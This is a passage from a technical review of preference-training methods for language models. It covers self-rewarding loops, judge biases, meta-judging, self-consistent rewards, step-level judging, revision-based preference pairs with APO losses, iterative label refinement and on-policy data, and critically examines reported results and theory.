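As DPO makes good responses more likely, four samples from the same model may also become too similar for the judge to rank reliably. Suppose the judge's score for each response has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge will rank two responses correctly about 76% of the time if their true difference is 1 point, but only about 56% of the time if it is 0.2 points. The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect, since a weak judge could also cause scores to stall.

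A bias in the judge can also grow from round to round. If the judge favours long responses, the trained model writes longer ones, then chooses the longest of those in the next round. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Mistral 7B Instruct this way.

| Model | Plain win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average reply length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.14% | 23.52% | 1,549 |
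| Round 1 | 26.09% | 26.74% | 1,916 |
| Round 2 | 27.20% | 24.82% | 2,446 |
| Round 3 | 28.44% | 24.01% | 2,871 |

Before correcting for length, the win rate rose by 12.3 points, slightly more than in the original experiment on Llama 2 70B. After the correction, the gain was only 0.5 points, and the corrected win rate fell in the last two rounds. Much of the original gain may therefore also have come from longer responses, although a 70B model is a better judge and might have improved in other ways.

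### Training the model to judge better

One way to address a weak judge is to train it during the loop. *Meta-Rewarding*, a method by Wu and colleagues, gives the model a third role as a "meta-judge" that compares its own judgments. As *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes it, the model judges a response several times, and the meta-judge compares pairs of these judgments on their accuracy, reasoning and use of the scoring rules. It sees each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. The method uses the results to rank the judgments, similar to a chess rating, and DPO trains the model to prefer the better ones. At the same time, the model learns to answer by training on ordinary pairs of responses.

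Silva and colleagues report that a training procedure that includes a meta-judge raised the model's win rate from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on ArenaHard. These figures compare the model before and after the whole procedure, so they do not show how much the meta-judge contributed. The meta-judge is also the same model as the judge, so the two may share biases, a problem that Silva and colleagues list as unsolved for meta-judging.

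### Using only labels that agree

A model trained with DPO can label a pair in two ways, by written judgment or by implicit reward. When Zhou and colleagues ran the standard loop on Mistral 7B, the two labels disagreed on about half of the pairs in every round, which is the rate expected by chance.

In February 2025 they proposed a method that trains the two to agree, called Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR). At each training step, the model labels the pairs in both ways. If one label is confident, with a probability above 0.7, an extra loss pulls the other towards it. The DPO loss applies only to pairs on which the labels agree:

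$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{1}[\text{labels agree}]\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{consistency}}$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the labels agree and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the extra loss.

Agreement can filter out errors if the two labels make different mistakes. Suppose they are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$, independently of each other. When they agree, the shared label is right with probability

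$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.6$, this is about 0.78, better than either label alone. If the written judgments are right only half the time, the result is 0.7, so agreement adds nothing to the implicit reward. The calculation fails if the labels share errors, such as a preference for long responses, and they probably do share some because both come from the same model.

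The next table compares SCIR with three other sources of labels. Every run used 4,000 prompts per round and the same SFT recipe for Mistral 7B, although the starting scores differ slightly.

| Labels | LC win rate at start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's written judgments | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% | +0.1 |
| The model's implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% | +3.5 |
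| Skywork, an external reward model | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% | +5.7 |
| SCIR | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% | +14.1 |

Implicit rewards did better than written judgments here, as they did for Kim and colleagues. The external reward model did better still, whereas in their study the implicit reward beat PairRM. Kim and colleagues used a different reward model and began with 2,000 labelled pairs, which provided training data for the implicit reward before the first round.

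SCIR has a large lead, but agreement is only one of the ways it differs from the other methods. It also averages four versions of the judging prompt, penalises length, updates the labels during training and adjusts the reference model. Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round with each part removed in turn. Removing the consistency loss lowered the score by 2.2 points, and using DPO on all pairs lowered it by 2.5. Neither drop is clearly larger than chance would produce, and no single part explains the 9-point lead over the external reward model. They also introduced the length penalty in different rounds for different models, which suggests that they tuned SCIR in ways they may not have tuned the other methods.

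### Judging one step at a time

The original loop did not make the model better at mathematics, where one bad step can make a long solution wrong. A single score for the whole solution does not show which step was wrong. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (March 2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues had the model judge individual steps instead.

The model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares them in pairs. The step that wins most often becomes the chosen response and the one that wins least often the rejected response, with the problem and earlier steps as the prompt. The solution continues from the chosen step. If all six candidates tie, the procedure goes back a step. DPO then trains the model on the chosen and rejected steps.

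Comparing steps also seems easier than scoring whole solutions. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge, its step comparisons agreed with human judgments at a rate of 0.88, compared with 0.32 for its scores of whole solutions.

Both loops ran for three rounds on two Qwen 2.5 Math models. The six-benchmark average includes two small tests, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). One extra correct answer on AIME raises the average by more than half a point. The last column leaves out both tests.

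| Model and method | Average after SFT | Average after three rounds | Gain, six benchmarks | Gain without AIME and AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 51.9 | 53.1 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3 | 55.7 | +4.4 | +2.6 |
| 72B, whole solutions | 57.1 | 55.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9 | 60.6 | +4.7 | +1.3 |

Judging steps did better in every comparison, though much of the 72B model's gain came from eight more correct answers on the two small tests. The starting scores also differ because the two methods used different judging examples.

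The models did not get better at judging over the three rounds. On 500 held-out pairs of steps, the 7B model's accuracy was 92.8% after SFT and 92.2% after the third round, and the 72B model's was 95.6% both times. Before SFT, they had scored 57.2% and 73.4%, so the improvement came from the judging examples used in SFT. The loop needed no outside judge while it ran, but OpenAI's o1 had written those examples, and a reward model trained on the human-labelled PRM800k dataset had selected the steps.

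### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical guarantee for a simplified loop. Their reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

For their practical methods, Yuan and colleagues use a written score as the reward, and Kim and colleagues use the change in a response's probability since SFT. Kim and colleagues also tested labels based on the current model's probability alone. In one round, these labels raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.57% to 12.83%, the smallest gain of the four labelling methods they compared.

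The effect of the simplified reward is easy to calculate. Putting it into the solution that underlies DPO gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty on drift. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, one round squares these and rescales them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. After a second round, the first answer has a probability of about 0.87. The order of the answers never changes. If the first answer is correct, the model gives it more often, and if it is wrong, the model becomes more confident in its mistake.

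The guarantee concerns this confidence. Let $y_t^*(x)$ be the model's most likely response to $x$. Fu and colleagues measure how unsure the model is at the start with

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If the top response has a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 100. The first result is a limit on what one round can do. For some problems, whatever the method, the top response still has a probability of at most one half on a share of prompts that is at least roughly $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce.

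Their main result is an upper limit after $T$ rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x) \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{S + R_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad S = \sqrt{1/c}, \qquad R_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0 \big/ (1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}$$

The left side is the chance that the model gives its top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. The result assumes that the class of possible models contains the ideal solution to each update and that the penalty on drift is small, with $\beta$ at most about $1/\sqrt n$. It also assumes that, for every prompt in every round, the top response has a probability of at least $c$ and a log-probability at least $\gamma$ higher than the runner-up's.

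More samples lower the whole limit, and more rounds lower $R_T$, the part that depends on $\kappa_0$. For example, if $nc = 81$, each round divides $R_T$ by about 3.2. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

The definition of $c$ undermines this conclusion. Since $c$ is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. $R_T$ is therefore at most $S$, and extra rounds can at most halve the limit, however many are run. A poor starting model still affects the result through $c$.

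The limit is also too loose for long responses. If the top response has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. With 4,000 samples, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ is then about 600, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Even where the limit is useful, it measures the model's confidence in its own answer, not whether people would prefer it. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as building internal consistency rather than fitting an outside preference.

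### Where the new information comes from

A label that a model calculates from its own weights can't add facts that the weights don't already contain. It can still improve the model's replies, because a model may recognise good responses more reliably than it produces them, and training on the labels makes those responses more likely. The benchmark results fit this explanation. SCIR more than doubled Mistral 7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but barely changed its scores on GSM8K (36.6 to 36.5) and MMLU, a test of general knowledge (60.0 to 59.7).

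The loops also received information from outside, mostly before they began.

| Study | Outside information about quality | Other outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Human rankings, used to select 1,630 judging examples | Llama 2-Chat wrote the prompts; Claude 2 compared checkpoints during training |
| Kim and colleagues | 2,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 | Prompts from UltraFeedback |
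| Zhou and colleagues | 2,000 judging examples | Prompts from the Alpaca dataset |
| Zhang and colleagues | Judging examples from o1 and a reward model trained on human labels | Maths problems from a public dataset; o1 divided its solutions into steps |

Kim and colleagues varied the number of labelled pairs and trained for two rounds each time. With about 500 pairs, the length-controlled win rate reached 10.4%, 2.5 points above DPO on those pairs alone. With about 6,000 pairs, it reached 18.5%, 7.2 points above DPO. The loop added more when it had more outside labels, though the exact figures are uncertain because different random sets of 2,000 pairs gave results from 13.8% to 16.4%.

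The loop can also run without labelled pairs. Starting from Mistral 7B Instruct, with the base model as the reference, it raised the length-controlled win rate by only 1.5 points, from 10.1% to 11.6%. The labels still drew on earlier outside data, because the difference between the two models reflects the instruction training that Mistral's developers had already given the Instruct model.

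## Pairs made by rewriting a response

Refined preferences pair a response with a version improved by a person or a model. In the most direct comparison with other sources, these pairs gave the largest gain of four datasets under one loss but almost no gain under DPO.

### How a rewrite makes a pair

In August 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced a procedure they call Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions. If $M$ is the model they want to train and $x$ is a prompt, the pair is

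$$y_l = M(x), \qquad y_w = \mathrm{Reviser}(x, y_l)$$

A judge needs at least two candidates, whereas a reviser needs only one response.

In their experiments, GPT-4 Turbo revised the responses. It was told to act as a teacher and make a student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging with as few changes as possible, copying everything that needed no correction. It wrote out its reasoning before the revision.

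Even a careful rewrite can include changes unrelated to the error it corrects. In one example, a user asked how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" was to a table of five restaurants. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that two of the five were in Paris, then gave the correct figure of three a few lines later. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the wrong figure and kept the outline, but it also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital and dropped the question at the end of Llama's answer.

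The changes are kept small because DPO can lower its loss by learning any difference between the two responses. If they differ in tone, length, layout and accuracy, the model may learn the preferred tone without becoming more accurate. With fewer irrelevant differences, more of the training signal concerns quality.

This procedure doesn't check whether the revision is better than the original. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discarded revisions that broke the required format or changed the length too much, which left about 29,000 pairs from 32,000 prompts. If a revision spoiled a correct answer but passed both filters, the pair stayed in the dataset with the wrong label. Rewriting also costs more than judging, because the expensive model has to write a whole response instead of a verdict.

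### A stronger reviser or the model itself

A stronger model can add facts and skills that the trained model lacks when it revises a response, so training on these pairs partly transfers its abilities to the trained model. People can also revise responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that Meta used human revisions when it developed Llama 3.1, though apparently to widen the quality gap between the paired responses rather than to keep the changes small.

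A model's revision of its own answer, like a self-rewarded label, can only draw on what the model already knows. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a simple version in which the model writes a draft and is then told to review it carefully and provide an improved version. If the model doesn't recognise a mistake in the draft, the revision will probably repeat it, and the pair will contain no information about that mistake.

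Recent self-revision methods often check whether the revision is better than the original. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a model revises its own solutions to problems for up to five rounds. The prompt states that the solution "contains errors or is incomplete" but gives no hint of the correct answer. This could lead the model to introduce an error into a correct solution, so the procedure keeps the final version only if its quality score is higher than the original's.

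*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a second model to write critiques, which the trained model uses to revise its responses. The original and the revision enter the DPO dataset as a pair only if the revision is judged better in a comparison of the two. Each round uses a fresh copy of the current model as the reference model, so only drift within that round is penalised. Both methods bring back the judgement that rewriting was supposed to replace, along with the judge's biases.

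A model can also produce a better response without seeing its first one. For the chosen responses in its safety data, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals the SFT model writes when given a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that leads it to refuse. The developers adopted the model's own refusals. These serve a similar purpose to rewrites, because a refusal in the model's usual style differs from its unsafe reply in fewer irrelevant ways.

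Developers can also train a model directly to revise its answers. *ThinkTwice* (2026) alternates between reinforcement learning on solving problems and on revising the model's own solutions, without turning the revisions into preference pairs.

### Four datasets from the same prompts

To compare refined pairs with other sources, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. After filtering, each contained 29,000 to 32,000 pairs. They used the "stronger model" dataset to test whether refined pairs help only because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses.

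| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Shared tokens | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | The better of two Llama answers | The worse of the two | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | The better of two UltraFeedback responses | The worse of the two | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger model | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |

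The shared-token figure is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both responses, divided by the number that appear in either. The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one response into the other. The refined pairs are only slightly more similar than two answers sampled from the same model, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say they are the most similar "by a wide margin". The refined pairs differ from the on-policy pairs mainly in who wrote the chosen response.

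The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with several losses, using 18 passes through the data, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and the same learning rate throughout. Before training, the model scored 41.45 on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard. The table shows the change in this score at the best of the 18 checkpoints, with the mean change over all 18 in brackets.

| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | SFT on chosen responses |
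|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined | +0.55 (−1.68) | +7.65 (+2.93) | −1.05 (−5.22) | +0.65 (−0.91) |
| On-policy judge | +4.00 (+0.56) | +4.65 (+0.02) | +3.65 (+1.60) | +0.65 (−0.91) |
| Off-policy judge | +1.10 (−0.74) | +0.80 (−1.99) | +2.70 (+0.64) | −1.95 (−1.63) |
| Stronger model | −5.00 (−6.94) | −1.70 (−2.72) | −6.50 (−12.51) | +2.45 (+0.49) |

The refined pairs ranked third when every dataset was trained with DPO, but first when each was trained with the loss that worked best for it. For the stronger model's answers, that loss was plain SFT.

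The SFT column contains at least one mistake. The refined and on-policy rows are identical, including the standard deviation in the original table, which suggests a copying error. In the off-policy row, the best change is below the mean, which is impossible.

SFT results are more believable on the August version of MixEval-Hard. On refined pairs, SFT on the chosen responses gave a mean gain of 0.92 points and APO-zero gave 4.39, so most of the gain required the rejected responses. On the on-policy pairs, SFT gave 2.55 points and the best loss that used both responses gave 3.06, so the chosen responses alone accounted for most of the gain.

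### Why the loss changes the ranking

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed anchored preference optimization (APO) to control the direction in which each response's probability moves, which DPO leaves open. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, meaning $\beta$ times the change in each one's log-probability, then the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

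$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The APO-zero loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely or the rejected one becomes less likely. The APO-down loss falls when the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the gap between the two stays wide.

Suppose that training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the log-probability of a long chosen response by 20 and lowers that of the rejected one by 30. The implicit rewards are then 2 and −3. In another run, the changes are −10 and −60, and the rewards are −1 and −6. The gap between the rewards is 5 in both runs, so the DPO loss is the same, 0.007. The APO-zero loss is −0.83 in the first run and −0.27 in the second, where the chosen response has become less likely.

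The gradient of APO-zero explains how it corrects this:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\beta\big[\delta(r_w)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \delta(r_l)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\delta(z) = \sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$, which is largest when $z$ is zero. Each response has its own weight. When the rewards are −1 and −6, the upward push on the chosen response has a weight of 0.197 and the downward push on the rejected one has a weight of 0.002. Training therefore concentrates on the chosen response. Under DPO, both pushes would have the same weight of 0.007, and the pair would have almost no further effect.

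At the first update, when both rewards are zero, DPO and APO-zero push the model in the same direction. They diverge only as training continues. On held-out pairs, the DPO runs behaved like APO-zero early in training, with higher rewards for both responses, and later like APO-down, with lower rewards for both.

That later phase is a problem for refined pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's revisions are usually better than Llama's answers, so training should make Llama more likely to write them. But the revisions start with a low probability under Llama because another model wrote the new parts, and DPO can reach a low loss without raising that probability. This explanation fits the results, since APO-down, which is designed to lower the probability of the revisions, performed worst of the losses on the refined pairs.

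With on-policy judging, Llama wrote both responses, and the chosen one was usually only a little better than Llama's average answer. Making that response slightly less likely does little harm, so the best changes under DPO, APO-zero and APO-down were within 1 point of each other. For the refined pairs, they differed by up to 8.7 points.

### How firm the lead is

The +7.65 is the best of 18 test scores, so it is probably too high. Averaging over all checkpoints avoids that problem but changes which loss is best. With the on-policy pairs, APO-down had the highest mean on both versions of MixEval-Hard, although the team expected APO-zero to suit this dataset. If each dataset is used with the loss that gave it the highest mean, the refined pairs lead by 1.3 points on both versions. That lead is smaller than the standard error of the difference between two separate scores on this benchmark, which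 is about 2.2 points.

The best checkpoint's 3.0-point lead is also uneven across questions. The trivia, exam and reading-comprehension questions together contribute only 0.2 points of it, because on-policy judging did better on the exams and reading. The other 2.8 points come from 323 questions in 13 smaller groups.

An appendix to the same paper gives a stronger reason for caution. APO-zero has no term that combines the two responses, so a developer can split each pair into two examples and apply the matching half of the loss to each. The objective averaged over the dataset is the same if preferred and rejected examples have equal weight. Only the grouping of examples into batches, and perhaps the number of updates, should differ.

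| Dataset and form of APO-zero | Mean change, June version | Mean change, August version |
|---|---|---|
| Refined, in pairs | +2.93 | +4.39 |
| Refined, split up | −1.49 | +1.13 |
| On-policy judge, in pairs | +0.02 | +2.19 |
| On-policy judge, split up | +1.31 | +3.92 |

After the pairs were split, the refined data went from leading the on-policy data by more than 2 points to trailing it by 2.8 points on both versions. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), another loss for separate examples, worked better for the refined data. When each dataset was trained with the better of these two losses, the refined and on-policy data scored within 0.2 points of each other on both versions. The ranking therefore depends on training details that have little to do with where the labels came from.

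On-policy judging had the larger gain on AlpacaEval 2. Together, the results show that refined pairs can match on-policy judging, but not that they are better.

GPT-4 Turbo is also far stronger than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which trailed it by 17 points on MixEval-Hard before training. The study did not test Llama revising its own answers, or GPT-4 Turbo revising those of an equally strong model. A team training one of the strongest available models therefore cannot assume it would get the same gain.

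### Stronger answers without a revision

Comparison with the stronger-model dataset provides better evidence that revision helps. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both datasets and Llama wrote the rejected ones, so the strength of the writer can't explain the difference in results. Under APO-zero, the best checkpoint trained on revised pairs gained 7.65 points, while the best one trained on unrevised answers lost 1.70.

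The unrevised GPT-4 Turbo answers were still useful for SFT. On the August version, SFT on these answers alone gave a mean gain of 2.73 points, whereas DPO on pairs with these answers as chosen and the model's own as rejected gave a mean loss of 4.40.

SFT makes GPT-4 Turbo's text more likely but doesn't directly make Llama's less likely. In the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen response and Llama wrote every rejected one, so a model can lower the DPO loss by avoiding anything typical of Llama, such as its layout or usual opening words, even when the content is correct. Refined pairs limit this effect because the chosen response keeps much of Llama's text.

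D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that the probabilities of the two responses changed similarly on both datasets during training, although the benchmark results differed greatly. A developer who watches only the loss and the gap between the responses would not notice the damage.

Preference training can also succeed on pairs made without revision. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, takes chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. Because the rejected responses come from a very weak model instead of the one being trained, moving away from them is less likely to remove something the trained model does well.

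The Olmo 3 developers also found that pairs labelled by a GPT judge did not help at first. They suspected that most of the responses were good and the pairs had too little contrast. They therefore deliberately widened the difference in quality by including responses from weaker models for every prompt and using the worst response as the rejected one. A minimal revision instead reduces the other differences between the two responses. For the chat data, the developers also removed pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens.

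A developer can also reduce the mismatch in style before preference training. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) first fine-tunes a student model on a teacher's responses, then runs DPO on new prompts with checked teacher responses as the chosen ones. The student has already learned to write like the teacher, so the pairs should differ less in style. The experiment keeps the chosen responses and the training procedure fixed and changes only how the rejected responses are made. This separates the effect of the rejected responses from the effects of other parts of the data, which the four-dataset comparison did not do.

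### When the model already writes better answers

Training a model on chosen responses that are worse than its own can lower its quality. The off-policy judge dataset carried this risk because weaker models wrote most of its chosen responses.

The results mostly fit that account. APO-down, which makes both responses less likely but lowers the rejected one further, had the highest mean on both versions of MixEval-Hard. APO-zero, which makes the weak chosen responses more likely, lost 2.0 points on average on the June version and 2.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 22.3 points and lengthened the average reply by 12,669 characters. That much growth suggests that the model often failed to stop writing, so weak chosen responses may not be the only cause of the lower score.

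A model can still learn from these pairs to avoid the faults of the worse response without copying the better one. DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both responses may help. DPO gained 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, slightly more than APO-down's 2.4.

A developer can check for the problem before training by having the starting checkpoint answer a few hundred prompts from the dataset and having a judge compare each answer with the chosen response. If the judge usually prefers the model's answers, the developer can switch to a loss like APO-down, replace the chosen responses, or drop the weakest pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model's scores to choose the loss for each pair, but they did not test this.

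Pairs refined by a stronger reviser are less exposed to this problem, because each revision starts from the model's own answer. This advantage fades when a team reuses the pairs to train a later model, because a revision that improved on the first model's answer may be worse than what the later model writes unaided.

### Refining until the judge prefers the earlier answer

A reviser can also work on the same response several times. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used one model, Llama 3.3 70B, both to revise answers and to decide when to stop.

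1. The model writes feedback on the current answer, covering its accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance.

2. It uses the feedback to write a new answer.

3. It compares the two answers on the same criteria. The procedure varies their order to limit position bias.

4. If the new answer wins, it replaces the current one and the loop continues. If the current answer wins, the loop ends and keeps it. The maximum is ten rounds.

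Running the loop on about 78,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 data produced chains of answers in which each revision beat the answer before it. Most chains contained only one or two revisions.

Checking each revision mattered more as the number of revisions grew. When the model kept revising without the judge, its fifth revision beat its second only 33% of the time, compared with 81% when the judge had to approve each step. In an example that asked for one sentence about summer, the unchecked answers grew steadily longer. Developers who make refined pairs through repeated revision therefore can't assume that the last version is the best.

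The judge became less reliable near the end of the chain. When Cayir and colleagues repeated the comparisons in random order, the judge preferred the first revision to the original answer every time. By the fourth revision, it agreed with its earlier verdicts about 80% of the time. When it compared the final answer with the rejected attempt that had ended the loop, agreement was close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

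If the judge accepts revisions at random half the time once the answers have stopped improving, the loop will add one unnecessary revision on average before it ends, and pairs of neighbouring answers from the end of a chain will have nearly random labels. A developer who wants preference pairs would do better to pair the original answer with an early revision or the final answer.

Cayir and colleagues used SFT on the last answer of each chain instead of training on pairs, so their experiment tests the effect of better examples, not preference optimization. They started from the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through preference training. They trained one copy of each model on the original answers and another on the refined ones. The table shows how often each judge preferred the copy trained on refined answers.

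| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| Gemini | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude | 62.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.3% | 72.1% |

The abstract gives a GPT-4 win rate of more than 74%, which does not match these results. All four judges favoured the refined data, but Llama 3.3 70B gave the 8B model a win rate 5 to 8 points higher than the others did. Llama 3.3 70B also wrote the refined answers, so its preference may partly be for its own style.

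The benchmark gains are smaller. On AlpacaEval 2, the 8B model scored 24.9% before the extra training, 34.8% after SFT on the original answers and 37.5% after SFT on the refined ones. For the 70B model, the scores were 39.4%, 51.7% and 54.3%. The original answers therefore provided most of the gain for both models. Refinement added less than 3 points, which is too small a difference to trust without a paired test. Refinement also raised the MT-Bench score from 6.9 to 7.5 for the 8B model and from 8.4 to 8.6 for the 70B model.

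In a test of the answers themselves, GPT-4 preferred the refined answer to the best of ten separate attempts 98.4% of the time. Both methods used about ten requests, since an average refinement chain had 3.4 rounds of three requests each. The high preference rate may partly reflect a polished style that GPT-4 favors. On a task with checkable answers, making an acronym from a title, refinement raised accuracy from 74.8% to 81.2%, a far smaller improvement than the preference rate suggests.

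### Correcting the supervised data instead

When labels are unreliable, a developer may gain more by using comparisons to correct the SFT data than by training on preference pairs. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested this in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, using tasks where the demonstrations (example responses) contained many errors.

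In most of the experiments, a small model simulated an unreliable person. It wrote the demonstrations for a larger model, and a classifier built from the same small model compared pairs of responses. The tasks were GSM8K maths problems, database queries, and instructions that included unsafe requests. The larger model was pretrained but had no instruction training, so the comparison starts from a true SFT checkpoint.

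SFT worked fairly well even on poor demonstrations. The larger model became more accurate than the small model that had produced them, but it also copied some of the errors. Further training with DPO on the unreliable comparisons produced little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse.

Iterative label refinement uses the same kind of comparison in a different way.

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a model on each.

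2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it did not train on. This avoids asking a model to correct an answer that it has just learned to copy.

3. Use the unreliable judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.

4. Replace demonstrations that lose. In the simulated experiments, the team limited the replacements to 15% of the data per round.

5. Train a new SFT model on the corrected data and repeat.

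The table gives Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K when the demonstrations and comparisons come from Gemma 2B. The middle row shows a version of DPO that compares the model's new answers with the old demonstrations.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO, new answers against demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
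| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

After four rounds, label refinement led DPO by 3.8 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. That result alone is borderline, but label refinement also led in the other three simulated settings, including two with a 70B model. DPO still fell short with pairs formed from old and new answers, and with three versions of its loss designed for noisy labels. The best of these losses reached 35.3% in the final round.

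Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to its penalty for drifting from the SFT model. A weak penalty lets the model fit the judge's mistakes, while a strong one keeps it too close to the SFT model to correct the errors it learned during fine-tuning. Label refinement avoids this problem because each round trains a new model on better data instead of adjusting the flawed SFT model.

The comparisons were necessary despite their errors. When the team replaced demonstrations with new answers without any comparison, performance fell on every task. Refine-n-Judge similarly found that unchecked revisions stopped improving the answers.

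The team repeated the test with human workers, who wrote demonstrations and compared responses under a time limit. They had about 30 seconds for each comparison and no access to search engines or chatbots. For a 70B model trained on 1,000 prompts, label refinement again improved on the SFT model and did better than DPO.

These results apply when the supervision is poor. When Ye and colleagues used a judge that knew the correct answers, DPO improved even SFT models trained on bad demonstrations. Preference training can also work with unreliable labels. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, training on only a weak model's most confident labels gave better results than training on a full set of human labels. But in their human study, Ye and colleagues used only the most confident 30% of comparisons for DPO, and label refinement still gave better results.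 Selecting confident labels is therefore not always enough, particularly when the SFT model was trained on bad demonstrations.

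## Whether the responses should come from the model being trained

On-policy responses work better than off-policy ones for some starting checkpoints and worse for others. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, ran DPO on the same prompts with either the model's own responses or the ones in UltraFeedback. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr 7B, an SFT model built on Mistral 7B, gained less than half as much.

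### Separating the writer from the labeller

Self-rewarded pairs are always on-policy, but a person or another model can also label on-policy responses. To isolate the effect of which model wrote the responses, researchers have to use the same labeller for on-policy and off-policy pairs. Sun and colleagues used PairRM, a small reward model, to label the on-policy pairs and relabel the UltraFeedback pairs, which GPT-4 had originally labelled.

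On-policy responses can help because DPO then acts on text that the model produces. Suppose a model often invents references when a user asks for sources. If one of its answers contains an invented reference and another doesn't, training on that pair directly discourages inventing references. A rejected response from another model may contain a fault that this model never makes. Lowering that response's probability changes the model's answers only through features that the two models' texts share.

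The drawback is that the chosen response can be no better than the best sample. If the model gives a good answer with probability $p$, the chance of at least one good answer in $n$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each sample has a probability $p = 0.2$ of being a good answer, eight samples include at least one good answer 83% of the time. If $p = 0.01$, eight samples include one only 8% of the time, and 64 samples only 47% of the time. When none of the samples is good, the labeller picks the least bad one and DPO trains the model towards it, even though a stronger model could have supplied a good answer at once.

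### Results by model

Sun and colleagues trained each model for two rounds on UltraFeedback prompts and tried every order of the two datasets. In on-policy rounds, they sampled two new responses per prompt from the current model. The table shows changes in the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after one round from each checkpoint. The last column shows how often PairRM ranked the checkpoint's own responses above UltraFeedback's before that round.

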